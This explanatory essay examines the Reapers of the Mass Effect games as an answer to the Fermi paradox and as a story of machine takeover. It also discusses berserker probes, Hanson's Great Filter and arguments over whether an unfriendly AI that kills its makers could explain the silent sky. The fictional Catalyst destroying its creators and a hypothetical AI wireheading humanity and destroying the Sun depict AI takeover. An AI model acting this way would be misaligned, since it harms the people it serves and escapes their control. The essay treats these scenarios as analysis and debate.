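# The Reapers of Mass Effect as an answer to the Fermi paradox and a story of machine takeover

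## Who the Reapers are and how the harvest works

The Canadian studio BioWare built its science-fiction series *Mass Effect* around a trilogy of role-playing games: *Mass Effect* (2007), *Mass Effect 2* (2010) and *Mass Effect 3* (2012). The player plays Commander Shepard, a human officer in the 2180s, when humanity is a newcomer among many spacefaring species. The main enemies throughout the trilogy are the Reapers, a fleet of sentient starships. About every 50,000 years they return to the galaxy for a harvest, in which they kill the civilizations that have learned to travel between the stars and turn some of them into new Reapers. They leave alone species that have not developed interstellar travel, which is how Stone Age humans survived the last harvest.

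The trilogy is unlikely to get a sequel soon. On 21 October 2026 BioWare announced that it was closing and that the next *Mass Effect* was canceled (Ortutay, *Video game developer BioWare shuts down, next 'Mass Effect' canceled*, 2026). *BioWare Update* (2026), from the studio's owner Electronic Arts, confirms both. Amazon is reportedly still going ahead with a television series (Kenneth Shepard, *BioWare's Closure Reportedly Won't Affect The Mass Effect TV Show*, 2026).

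People with no interest in games bring up the Reapers because their story offers an answer to the Fermi paradox. The Milky Way holds at least a hundred billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. If life and intelligence are even modestly common, some civilizations should have had an enormous head start on ours. Ships moving at a few percent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in a few million years, a small fraction of its age. Yet astronomers have found no trace of anyone. This mismatch between expectation and evidence is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. In *Mass Effect*, many other civilizations did exist, but the Reapers killed them at regular intervals.

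The fan-written Mass Effect Wiki describes the Reapers as shaped roughly like cuttlefish and ranging in size from 160 metres to more than two kilometres. The games use "organic" for biological beings and "synthetic" for artificial ones, and a Reaper combines the two: "billions of organic minds, uploaded and conjoined within immortal machine bodies". The name "Reapers" comes from the Protheans, who dominated the galaxy in the previous cycle (the period from one harvest to the next) and died at the end of it. Judging by one ancient Reaper corpse, the fleet is at least a billion years old. An ancient species called the Leviathans had built an artificial intelligence, the Catalyst, to stop organics and synthetics from killing each other. The Catalyst turned on the Leviathans and processed them into a starship, the first Reaper.

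### One cycle, in order

At the start of a cycle, the Reapers are hibernating in dark space, the mostly starless gulf between galaxies. They hibernate there because they are vulnerable in that state and nobody will come across them by accident. Even awake, they can be destroyed. One of the large ships can take the fire of four dreadnoughts, the heaviest warships that other species build, before its shields begin to weaken, but a concentrated fleet can still destroy it. Most stages of the harvest serve to prevent such a fleet from assembling.

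While the others sleep, one Reaper stays in the galaxy as a vanguard and decides when to begin the next harvest. In Shepard's day that Reaper is Sovereign, which everyone at first takes for the flagship of Saren, a rogue agent of the galactic government.

The Reapers use the mass relays and the Citadel as bait. Mass relays are huge devices that send a ship across the galaxy almost instantly. A species new to spaceflight finds one, learns to use it, follows it to others, and eventually reaches the Citadel, a vast space station at the hub of the network. The station is empty and in working order, maintained by silent creatures called keepers, who want nothing in return. Because all the routes meet there, the leading species have made it their capital in cycle after cycle. The Protheans moved in as earlier species had, but in Shepard's time nearly everyone wrongly believes that they built the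 station and the relays.

The Citadel is itself an enormous relay whose other end lies in dark space. Shepard learns this late in the first game. GameBanshee's *Ilos*, a walkthrough of the level, describes the station as a trap that the Reapers have used for millions of years as their foothold in the galaxy. To spring the trap, the vanguard signals the station, which then signals the keepers to open the relay.

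A side quest supplies some physical evidence for this. An amateur researcher called Chorban asks Shepard to scan the 21 keepers on the Citadel. In the second game, Chorban writes back that whoever made Sovereign also engineered the keepers, millions of years ago, and that the keepers are supposed to react to a signal about every 50,000 years. Chorban gets the dates from genetic variation. The last signal would have gone out around the time the Protheans vanished, and the next is about due, but nobody on the Citadel will listen.

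The Reapers arrive inside their enemies' capital, the Citadel. Their first strike kills the galaxy's leaders before they can organize a defence and gives the Reapers the Citadel's records, which show where everybody lives. Next the Reapers take control of the relays and cut the star systems off from one another, so none can send reinforcements to the rest. They then attack the systems in whatever order they like, using the records to hunt down survivors. The games site Giant Bomb notes that the attack on the Protheans lasted for centuries.

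The Reapers leave much of the work to their victims. Any organic who spends too long near a Reaper, or near certain objects that Reapers have made, comes to believe that the Reapers are right and will do anything to serve them. This process, called indoctrination, is permanent and almost impossible to resist, and it eventually leaves the victim a slave who can no longer think. Reapers can control how quickly this happens, and they indoctrinate useful people slowly, leaving them enough free will to stay good at their jobs. Ideally, the victim never notices and takes the new convictions for their own. A few well-placed converts can hand a whole civilization to the Reapers. When the Reapers occupy Earth in the third game, they broadcast invitations to human leaders to come aboard and negotiate peace, but only to get them inside.

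The Reapers also turn the dead and the captured into soldiers. Spikes called dragon's teeth convert their bodies into husks, mindless cyborgs that the Reapers drop onto battlefields as shock troops, so the defenders' losses add to the Reapers' army.

In the last stage of the harvest, the Reapers break down a captured population and build the material into a new Reaper, with a core shaped like the species it was made from and a standard hull. In *Mass Effect 2*, Shepard finds a half-finished one, a giant human skull, arms and ribcage made from tens of thousands of abducted colonists. A complete one would take millions. EDI, the artificial intelligence aboard Shepard's ship, guesses that this is how Reapers reproduce. The Reapers genetically rebuild some captives as servants instead. The Collectors, who abduct the colonists, are what remains of Protheans altered in this way. When the harvest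 is over, the fleet returns to dark space and leaves the relays and the Citadel in place for the next civilizations.

### The Prothean sabotage

A Prothean research station on the planet Ilos kept the harvest in Shepard's lifetime from beginning without warning, as all the others had. The scientists there had been taking the mass relays apart to see how they worked, and they had a prototype relay of their own, the Conduit, that led to the Citadel. The Reapers never came for them because the opening attack had mistakenly destroyed the records of the station's existence. The staff went into cold sleep and left a computer program called Vigil to watch over them until the Reapers had gone.

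Power ran short before the war ended, so Vigil began switching off sleep pods, starting with those of the least essential people. By the end of the war only twelve scientists were alive, too few to rebuild the species. They spent decades studying how their civilization had fallen and identified the keepers as the weak point in the Reapers' method. The keepers had evolved to respond only to the Citadel, so a Reaper could reach them only through the station. The scientists travelled through the Conduit and altered the Citadel's signal to the keepers before dying out like the rest of the Protheans.

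Some 50,000 years later, Sovereign gives the order and the keepers ignore it. One Reaper cannot survive the combined fleets around the Citadel, so someone has to open the relay by hand from inside. Sovereign indoctrinates Saren to do this and recruits an army from among the geth, a species of networked machines. The first game follows this plan. Saren reaches the Citadel in 2183 through the same Conduit, but Shepard stops him and the defending fleets destroy Sovereign.

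The sabotage may not have delayed the Reapers by many years. The remaining Reapers set out for the galaxy under their own power. In an add-on to the second game, Shepard or the human military slows them a little further by destroying the relay they were heading for, which wipes out a star system with 300,000 people in it. They still arrive in 2186, three years after Sovereign's defeat. The delay is longer if counted from Sovereign's failed order, which came some time before its defeat, but it is still tiny compared with a cycle of 50,000 years.

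The Reapers can fly into the galaxy within three years, but the third game suggests why they usually enter through the Citadel instead. Coming in from the edge, they still crush one of the major powers and take Earth within days, but they can't open with a strike that destroys the galaxy's leadership. The other species still have governments and fleets and can still use the relays, so Shepard can travel among them and build the kind of coalition that the harvest normally rules out. The Reapers' perfect record seems to owe at least as much to the surprise the Citadel gives them as to their firepower.

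### What Sovereign says about the relays

Shepard first hears about the cycle from Sovereign, which appears as a hologram at Saren's base on the planet Virmire. Amid its threats, Sovereign explains that the Protheans did not make the Citadel or the relays but found them, as others had before. The relays are Reaper technology, and because civilizations build on them, Sovereign says, "your society develops along the paths we desire".

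The relays shape how species develop as well as luring them. A species that finds near-instant travel already available has little reason to invent its own. It settles where the relays lead, designs its ships and trade around them, and never develops the slower, independent kind of starflight that would let it manage without them. Its neighbours do the same. When the Reapers wake, they already know their opponents' routes and seat of government because they supplied both. Drew Karpyshyn, the lead writer of the first two games, has described the Reapers in similar terms, saying they know that the way to control organic life is to direct how it turns out. Most of the geth see a similar danger and refuse Sovereign's gifts, preferring to develop in their own way.

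Sovereign is a biased witness, and in the same conversation it claims that the Reapers have no beginning and no end, which the third game contradicts. But sources with no reason to favor Sovereign support its account of the relays. Vigil tells the same story from the side of the defeated Protheans, and Chorban works out part of it from the keepers' genetics.

### A motive that came late

Sovereign refuses to tell Shepard why the Reapers harvest organics, insisting that they could not understand the reason. Vigil does not know either, because the Protheans never found out why the Reapers were killing them.

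In 2007 that silence suited the kind of villain BioWare wanted. Karpyshyn told Kotaku that the team was trying to get away from the Borg, the cyborgs of *Star Trek* who absorb other species, and took its lead from H. P. Lovecraft, the American horror writer whose ancient gods are so far beyond human beings that contact with them drives people mad. The Reapers are "the science fiction version of the elder gods". Karpyshyn also meant them to be creators as well as destroyers, as a way of exploring what a god might be in a universe with a scientific basis. (There is a debt to older games too. Sovereign sounds a good deal like the Ur-Quan, the conquering aliens of the *Star Control* series.)

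Indoctrination is probably the most Lovecraftian thing about the Reapers. In *Mass Effect 2*, a research team goes insane inside a Reaper that has drifted as a wreck for 37 million years. One of the scientists leaves a recording saying that even a dead god can dream, which is close to what Lovecraft wrote about his monster Cthulhu. Giving a god like that a motive is unnecessary and would arguably make it less frightening.

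But the trilogy's ending had to give a reason for the harvest. Two of the ideas that BioWare considered and dropped had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. Both involved dark energy, which is cosmology's name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, and which the games treat more freely as a force that organics can tap. In one version, using dark energy does cumulative damage that brings the end of the universe closer, and the Reapers kill civilizations to make them stop. In the other, the universe is heading for a collapse, a Big Bang in reverse, and the Reapers concentrate on species with a talent for "biotics", the games' telekinetic powers, to try to prevent it. A trace of these ideas may survive in *Mass Effect 2*, where scientists study a star that is ageing much too fast and suspect that dark energy is the cause. The third game never explains the star's ageing.

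The motive BioWare settled on appears in the last minutes of *Mass Effect 3*, when the Catalyst tells Shepard that the Reapers harvest organics to save them from the synthetics they would otherwise build. The Leviathans came later still, in an add-on. The series had featured the fear of machines turning on their makers from the start, through the geth, but had not given it as the Reapers' reason. The late explanation probably accounts for some of the inconsistencies in the finished story. Sovereign talks about organic life with open contempt, which is odd if it serves a plan to preserve that life, and the Reapers begin their campaign by arming synthetics against the organics they are supposed to protect. The relays, the keepers and the sleeping fleet were all in place in 2007, five years before players heard the Catalyst's argument, and they would work just as well if that argument were wrong.

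## Could the harvest keep a galaxy silent?

If the relays, the Citadel and the sleeping fleet were real and had been at work in the Milky Way for a billion years, would astronomers on Earth see and hear nothing? The games never needed to get this right, but we can answer much of the question with some fairly simple calculations.

### Berserkers

The idea that killer machines explain the silence is older than the games, and astronomers call it the berserker hypothesis. The name comes from the American science-fiction writer Fred Saberhagen, whose story "Fortress Ship" appeared in the magazine *If* in January 1963. His berserkers are huge spaceships run by artificial intelligence, left over from a long-finished war, that can wipe out the life of whole planets. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Berserkers* lists their many descendants in fiction and refers readers to *Mass Effect*.

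The astronomer and novelist David Brin discussed the idea in a scientific journal under the name "deadly probes". His paper, *The Great Silence* (1983), applies the Fermi paradox to self-replicating probes as well as to their makers. Such a probe arrives at a star, builds copies of itself from local rock and metal, and sends them on to other stars. *The 'Great Silence'*, a set of lecture notes on Brin's paper, supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid. A single such species could fill the galaxy with probes that wait for new radio traffic and then "home in on the signals with powerful bombs", as Brin writes in *Xenology*, a popular essay. Civilizations would then die soon after discovering radio. Brin adds that Earth can no longer call back its early television broadcasts, such as *I Love Lucy*.

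This idea sounds like pulp, but it does well on a test that many more sober proposals fail. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the proposed solutions, Ćirković (2009) follows Brin in preferring explanations that need only a few independent causes. Self-destruction can explain the silence only if every civilization independently destroys itself, while deadly probes require a single cause. Brin judged deadly probes to be one of only two hypotheses that fit both this principle and the observations.

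Scientists still use the idea. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, derives a "Berserker strategy" from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. On this reasoning, if two civilizations know nothing of each other and will interact only once, each does best by striking first. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) discusses the strategy alongside the "dark forest", in which civilizations survive by hiding from one another.

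The Reapers are berserkers of an odd kind. Berserker probes act on their own, and in one version of the hypothesis they turn deadly by accident, when a copying error in one probe passes to its offspring. The Reapers answer to a single controller, the Catalyst, so they can strike everywhere in one campaign and then all leave. They also preserve what they kill, in their fashion, while Saberhagen's machines simply want life gone. (The Inhibitors of Alastair Reynolds's novels, who may be destroying civilizations for ultimately benevolent reasons, are closer relatives.)

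The Reapers are a better answer to the Fermi paradox because they spare young species. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, argued that berserkers able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very probably have reached and destroyed humanity too, even if they multiplied slowly. Our existence is therefore evidence against such berserkers, but it is much weaker evidence against machines that leave Stone Age hunters alone and come back later.

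The Reapers' timing does less to explain a silent galaxy. Brin's probes respond to a radio signal, so their victims fall silent soon after they first transmit. The Reapers let civilizations last for thousands of years between harvests and spread as far as they like.

### Mass Effect as a solution

*'Mass Effect' Solves The Fermi Paradox?*, a Scientific American blog post by the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, is the best-known attempt to treat the games as a serious answer. It appeared in 2012, a few weeks after the trilogy ended. Scharf finds three mechanisms in the story. The most advanced species in the galaxy spends most of its time asleep outside it. A purge every 50,000 years stops anyone else from spreading very far. The relays and the Citadel draw young civilizations in, which leaves them less inclined to explore.

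The Reapers' dormancy resembles an idea in the academic literature, Sandberg's "aestivation hypothesis" (aestivation is the summer version of hibernation), in which advanced civilizations lie dormant until a later, colder age of the universe. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, writes in its introduction to an interview with Sandberg that such aliens would probably keep local outposts that we wouldn't notice until we broke their rules. Sovereign, the Reapers' vanguard, is an outpost of this sort.

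Scharf declines to give odds on the scenario, remarking that it would be supremely ironic if a game turned out to be right. He is more interested in the general idea of something, not necessarily artificial, that switches on every so often and clears large parts of the galaxy. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way may have had a very large outburst 25,000 to 50,000 years ago, and Scharf wonders whether such events could harm spacefaring species. They probably wouldn't do so everywhere at once. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, cites an estimate that radiation from the black hole could synchronize the fates of planets over distances of about ten thousand light-years, which is a small part of the galaxy. No known natural event covers the whole galaxy, whereas the Reaper fleet can go anywhere because it was written that way.

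Kyle Munkittrick discusses the Fermi paradox only near the end of his 2012 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He spends most of the essay arguing that *Mass Effect* matters because it takes seriously Lovecraft's picture of a universe in which humans count for nothing. In his reading, the series answers Fermi's question with "They have been consumed." He uses this answer to show how bleak the story is and does not ask whether consuming everyone would leave the galaxy silent.

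Matthew Williams wrote about the berserker hypothesis for Universe Today in 2020 and covered it in a podcast episode in 2023. The episode's page at Stories by Williams lists *Mass Effect* as berserker fiction, alongside *Star Trek*, *Babylon 5* and *Battlestar Galactica*. Williams calls the idea "science fiction gold" but thinks several lines of research make it unlikely. He is judging berserkers in general, and the Reapers differ from them enough to need a separate check.

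### How far a civilization gets in one cycle

None of the three does the arithmetic, but a rough version is easy. (The conversions into cycles and fractions of the galaxy below are back-of-the-envelope figures, not published ones.)

If a civilization starts expanding the day after a harvest, in ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, it will have spread 5,000 light-years from home when the Reapers return 50,000 years later. The disc of the Milky Way is about 50,000 light-years in radius, so the settled region would cover about 1% of it. The real share would be smaller, because this calculation allows no stops on the way and no time for anyone to evolve. The dates in *Exploring the Mass Effect timeline pre Shepard*, a blog post by the shop Green Man Gaming, give the Protheans about 20,000 years between their first spaceflight and the Reapers' arrival. At the same speed, they would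 have covered less than 0.2% of the disc.

Compare this with published estimates of how long it takes to fill the whole galaxy:

| Estimate | Years | Cycles of 50,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ships close to the speed of light | 150,000 | 3 |
| Michael Hart's 1975 range, at a tenth of light speed | 650,000 to 2 million | 13 to 40 |
| Self-replicating probes | 4 million to 300 million | 80 to 6,000 |
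| A wave of probes at roughly the speed of Voyager | up to 2 billion | up to 40,000 |

*The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) gives Hart's range, and *Interstellar Probes* (2026), from the same site, gives the fastest and slowest cases. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives the range for self-replicating probes. In none of the listed cases is the galaxy filled before the next harvest. That would require travelling faster than light, which itself takes 50,000 years to get from the centre of the disc to the rim. BioWare presumably chose 50,000 years for other reasons, but it is about the longest interval between harvests that guarantees an unfilled galaxy.

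So far this supports Scharf's second mechanism, as long as each harvest is thorough. But Wiley points out that self-replicating probes are practically immune to the death of the society that sent them, since they can keep copying themselves without it. Wiley estimates how many should be in our solar system by now by multiplying the number of societies that have ever lived around any star (100,000 to 10 billion, counting colonies), the share that launch probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each sends (one to ten) and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The result is between a hundred and a hundred billion probes. Wiley calls this absurd and takes the absurdity as a measure of how hard the paradox is. The estimate also indicates how much the Reapers would have to catch. A billion years allows about 20,000 harvests, and one family of probes that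 escaped an early harvest and every later one would have had ample time to reach every star.

The relays may help keep the galaxy silent. If they stop species from developing slow starflight of their own, they also stop them from building slow probes, which are the most dangerous kind of leak.

But the relays also undermine the calculation about ships. The purge works against slow expansion because 50,000 years is too short for slow ships to spread a species across the galaxy, but the Reapers built the relays to make expansion fast. In the Mass Effect Wiki's chronology, the asari find the Citadel in 580 BCE, the salarians arrive in 520 BCE, and the two species have founded a joint government there by 500 BCE. A ship at a tenth of light speed would have traveled eight light-years in those 80 years. The Protheans, who would have stayed in one region of the galaxy if they had relied on slow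 ships, ran a galaxy-wide civilization.

A galaxy like that leaves traces in many more places. In the games some are on Mars, and as Scharf notes, humans have to get there before they learn what has been going on. Hart's original form of the Fermi paradox rests on the absence of any sign that aliens have come to the solar system. In *Mass Effect* the signs exist, but humans haven't looked hard enough to find them. This is a good answer to Fermi, and Forgan allows that a probe might yet turn up in the outer solar system. But it would work just as well if the aliens were still alive, so it makes the harvest less necessary.

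### Why radio is harder

Ćirković points out that the Fermi paradox includes our failure to detect anyone at a distance, as well as the absence of visitors. A purge can stop a civilization's ships, but radio signals already sent keep travelling at the speed of light after their senders are dead.

PC Gamer's *Major events in the Mass Effect timeline* puts the fall of the Protheans in 48,000 BCE, about 50,000 years ago. Their last transmissions have since travelled 50,000 light-years, so any Prothean world closer to Earth than that has gone quiet. The last signals from a world 10,000 light-years away would have reached Earth about 40,000 years ago. Signals from the far side of the galaxy are still arriving, because the Sun is about 26,000 light-years from the centre and the most distant part of the disc is about 76,000 light-years away. If the Protheans broadcast for the whole 20,000 years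 after they took to space, Earth should now be receiving transmissions from their worlds between 50,000 and 70,000 light-years away. That band covers more than a quarter of the disc by area, though stars are sparser there than towards the middle.

The harvest does silence every civilization from before the Protheans' cycle. The previous cycle ended around 100,000 years ago, and its last signals have passed us from every part of the galaxy. Only the most recent victims could still be audible, which is a fairly good result for the Reapers and much better than longer cycles would give them.

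Living civilisations are harder to hear than extinct ones because their signals have had less time to spread. The Citadel's government is about 2,700 years old by the time of the games. Radio sent from one of its worlds at its founding would have covered about 0.3% of the galaxy's disc, so only fairly close neighbours could hear it. The krogan species fought a nuclear war in 1900 BCE and presumably had radio by then, but their signals would have travelled only about 3,900 light-years by today. Earth could have been too far away to hear any of this, though that becomes less likely as the number of colonies grows, since relays can put a new transmitter close to anyone.

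Radio leaks are much less of a problem for Brin's probes. If they kill a species 200 years after its first broadcast, the signal is a shell 200 light-years thick, which passes any listener in 200 years. The Prothean shell would be a hundred times thicker. According to the lecture notes on Brin's paper, species that know about deadly probes may also be careful not to leak radio at all, so the threat itself helps keep the galaxy quiet. The Reapers depend on nobody knowing about them, so species have no such reason to stay quiet.

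For the sky to be silent, then, the signals themselves have to be faint or of a kind we can't receive, and they plausibly are. Radio leaking in all directions is 250,000 times weaker at 50,000 light-years than at 100. According to the same lecture notes, no one outside a narrow, directed beam could detect the traffic on it. A galaxy in which people talk faster than light, as they do in the games, may also have little use for radio over long distances. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Fermi Paradox* treats this as a separate answer to the paradox, in which space is full of conversation and we have the wrong equipment to hear it. Like the ruins on Mars, it explains the silence whether or not anything is destroying civilizations.

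Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on radio. Ellery reports a suggestion that civilizations build their first starships a few hundred to a few thousand years after their first radio, which would make an expanding sphere of radio signals a more likely sign of them than a probe. Ellery disagrees and expects self-replicating machines within about a century of radio. If so, the missing probes are still the main puzzle, and the Reapers look like a better answer to the Fermi paradox.

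### When probes eat probes

A few researchers have built mathematical models of machines preying on one another across the galaxy, though these may not be a good test of the Reapers. The models build on a 2005 proposal by Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand that some self-replicating probes might mutate and begin to consume the others for parts. This could thin the population until we would not expect to see any probes.

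The standard tool for such a question is the Lotka–Volterra model, which biologists use for foxes and rabbits. If *x* is the number of ordinary probes and *y* the number of predators, then

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

Here α is the rate at which ordinary probes copy themselves, and β is the rate at which predators consume them. Predators multiply by feeding, at rate δ, and break down at rate γ. With nothing else added to the model, the two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Predators multiply until they run short of prey and die back, and then the prey recover.

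Forgan gave each of 500 simulated stars its own pair of equations and linked the stars into a network, so that both kinds of probe could travel between neighbours. The stars lay in the belt of the galaxy that some astronomers consider most suitable for life. Most runs also capped the number of prey each star could support. With identical stars, the populations rose and fell about every nine million years and then settled to a steady level. When travel between stars was very slow, settling took 200 to 400 million years. When conditions differed from star to star, the swings could continue. But in every case plenty of prey probes survived throughout, and Forgan concluded that predation is "in effect not a solution at all". Forgan acknowledges that the model has limits. For example, its stars don't move and never run out of raw material.

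Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that foxes are a poor guide. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe could presumably still mine asteroids, as its ancestors did. They added a term for this, and another for the steady trickle of ordinary probes mutating into predators:

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

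*A* is the rate at which predators grow by mining, and *B* is the rate of mutation. As long as *A* is larger than γ, so that predators can support themselves without hunting, the outcome changes completely, because the original probes die out and the predators multiply exponentially, about as fast as the originals would have without predators. The galaxy still fills with probes, so the paradox remains unresolved.

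Neither result applies very directly to the Reapers. In these models the prey are machines, and the question is why we see none, whereas the Reapers hunt civilizations. Their numbers don't rise and fall with the supply of prey, because they sleep when it is scarce, and like farmers they deliberately leave the next generation to grow up. Wiley had argued before either model that predators could never catch a wave of probes spreading outwards, because they would have to stop and copy themselves just as often as their prey. The Reapers don't have to chase anyone from star to star in this way, because they travel faster than light and, when the trap works, begin at the centre of the network.

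Chen and colleagues' result does imply, however, that in any story of this kind, a killer that succeeds everywhere should itself be visible to astronomers. Berserkers that fill the galaxy have this problem, unless they are very good at hiding. The Reapers avoid it by going away, so Scharf's first mechanism, the hibernation in dark space, helps the theory more than it might seem to. It would help even more if they took the relays with them.

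## Are the Reapers a Great Filter?

The Reapers could keep one galaxy fairly quiet. Whether people should take a quiet sky as a warning is a separate question, usually approached through an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists the stages between a lifeless star system and a civilization that spreads through space, including the first thing that reproduces, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals with big brains, "where we are now" and finally a "colonization explosion". Scientists have plausible stories for why none of these steps is especially improbable, yet none of the billion trillion stars in the observable universe seems to have produced the last stage. At least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops almost everything from reaching the last stage.

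We have already been lucky if the hard steps are behind us, but if they lie between us and the stars, almost every civilization that gets this far fails. Hanson therefore thinks that evidence of aliens would be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our chances are from here.

Hanson's preferred explanation puts most of the filter in biology. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), a symposium paper on Hanson's idea, goes through the arithmetic. The explanation has nine hard biological steps, each of which would typically take 30 billion years but took about 0.3 billion on Earth, a chance of roughly 1 in 100. Getting a suitable star and planet has the same odds, as does avoiding self-destruction at the end. Multiplying these eleven factors gives 10⁻²², and the observable universe has about 10²² stars. Even this comparatively optimistic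 version gives humanity a 99% chance of failing at the last step.

*Mass Effect* contains two candidates for a filter that lies ahead of us. A civilization's own machines might destroy it, or the Reapers might, which the Catalyst created to prevent the first danger. The philosopher Charlie Huenemann reads the games as a version of the view that superintelligent machines end every civilization. The Catalyst believes roughly this, but in the story the Reapers empty the galaxy, usually before a civilization's own machines could destroy it.

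### The trouble with blaming hostile AI

Wilman and colleagues summarize the astronomer Michael Garrett's 2024 argument that a civilization's own AI could destroy it. AI is advancing much faster than spaceflight, so a civilization will probably build a superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. If the superintelligence then destroys its makers, technological civilizations last only 100 to 200 years. Garrett puts that lifetime into the Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many civilizations we could hear from. Even with optimistic values for everything else, he gets one or two in the galaxy at any time.

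This counts the makers and leaves out the machines. Katja Grace raised the problem in 2010, and Hanson took it up that year in a blog post, *Beware Future Filters*. Gregory Lewis set it out at more length in a forum essay of 2012, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The filter is whatever stops matter from turning into something that expands through space and lasts. A machine that does so has passed the filter, even if its makers are dead.
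2. An AI able to destroy its makers would be very capable, and more matter and energy would help it with almost any goal. It would probably spread.
3. If this were the usual fate of civilizations like ours, we should see such machines at work among the stars, or one of them should have reached Earth and killed us.
4. We see nothing, and we are still here.
5. So an AI that spreads can't be what usually happens to civilizations like ours.

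A hostile AI, in other words, replaces one visible civilization with another, and the silence is as puzzling as before.

One of Lewis's readers disputed the third step. Machines travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would cross the whole galaxy only about a century behind the light that revealed them. Few civilizations would see them coming, and those already reached would be gone, so the young civilizations still alive would see an empty sky. But such machines would also have used up most of the planets early on. Other readers replied that nearly all civilizations with empty skies should then live in a much younger universe than ours, which makes it odd that we appeared so late.

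Lewis's argument has an awkward consequence for anyone who worries about both the filter and AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a million civilizations have reached our stage near enough, and long enough ago, for us to notice an AI that spread from any of them. If one in a thousand produced such an AI, there should be a thousand of them, but we see none. Either far fewer than a million civilizations got this far, in which case the filter is mostly behind us, or AIs that spread are extremely rare. So the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect this kind of AI to be the main danger, and vice versa.

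None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis points out that a planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and that life might have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the AI it builds. If no other civilization has ever built an AI, the absence of visible aliens is no evidence about what happens to civilizations that do.

### An AI that stays at home

The second step is the weak point, because an unambitious AI, one whose values give it no use for the rest of the universe, could kill its makers and leave the sky as empty as before. A reader of Lewis's essay imagines an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It wires everybody's brain for permanent pleasure, works out how to blow up the Sun, and shuts down because its task is complete.

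Another reader objected that a machine wanting to be as sure as possible of success might still send out probes, in case the Sun had somehow survived or passing aliens tried to rebuild it. If sending probes takes few resources, even a modest goal can be a reason to spread.

They may be very cheap. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. It needs about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collector in space gathers in a few hours, and it could cross the galaxy's disc in ten million years. Ivliev reduces the decision to an inequality:

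*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place. *V* is the value the civilization puts on its own survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of sending backups to other stars. Since *c* is tiny, almost any civilization that cares about the long term should send some. Ivliev is responding to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argued earlier in 2026 that civilizations guided by rational AI might give up on galactic expansion because the motives for it are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about the prestige but thinks the backups would still be worth having.

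The inequality doesn't rule out unambitious AI. Once the machine in the Sun example has finished its work, its *V* is zero, so it has nothing to back up. But such a machine has to be unusual, and hostile AI can explain the silence only if nearly every hostile AI in history was equally unusual. As Ivliev says of non-expansion in general, a single exception could seed a large region within a few million years.

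Ivliev also gives a reason to doubt the third step. A machine civilization might spread through small, low-power probes that lie dormant most of the time, and searches for the waste heat of huge engineering projects would miss it. Ivliev still expects an old machine civilization to have left something in or near the solar system, and since nothing has been found, concludes that none arose within reach of us. The filter would then come before machines can run and extend industry in space with little help, a stage Ivliev guesses is 50 to 200 years away for humanity. This conclusion relies heavily on the search for alien artifacts, which Ivliev describes as underdeveloped, so we may have found no probes only because nobody has looked for them.

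### One machine to stop the others

The Reaper scenario depends on much less luck, because only one AI has to be quiet. The Catalyst destroyed the civilization that built it and has since killed everyone who might build a rival. Between harvests its fleet withdraws from the galaxy. Other AIs, however ambitious, don't last long enough to spread.

Wilman and colleagues describe deadly probes, or berserkers, as in some ways an offshoot of the threat from unaligned AI. In *Mass Effect*, an AI turns on its makers once, when the Leviathans' creation rebels and builds the Reapers, which then destroy the civilizations that come later. This also removes the tension that Lewis found, since the filter can lie ahead of us and still be caused by a hostile AI. *Beware Future Filters* rules out visible unfriendly AI as a possible future filter but keeps "unfriendly aliens" as a candidate. The Reapers belong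 in the second category, even though an AI built them.

The games only partly explain why the Reapers don't settle the galaxy. Hanson could see why someone might send out killer probes, but not why the probes wouldn't also settle the systems they visited. Settling would give them more probes to fight with and deny resources to competitors. The Reapers leave planets alone so that new species can develop there. That explains why they would spare living worlds, but they could presumably use lifeless ones without losing anything.

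Hanson's paper includes one scenario that is surprisingly close to theirs. The first civilization to expand has a strong central government, can travel faster than light, and happens to care a great deal about keeping the universe looking natural. It spreads before anyone else can and enforces its preferences on all latecomers. Hanson thinks this unlikely but at least minimally plausible, and both conditions matter. Without a central government, the colonists who grabbed more resources would come to outnumber those who held back. Without faster-than-light travel, no single power could get everywhere first, so nearly every civilization would have to share the same taste for conservation. The Catalyst meets both conditions, as a single controller with a faster-than-light fleet and a head start of a billion years. (A reader of Lewis's essay proposed something similar under the name "The Berzerker's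 Garden", with hidden outposts in the crust of every planet.)

### Almost no exceptions

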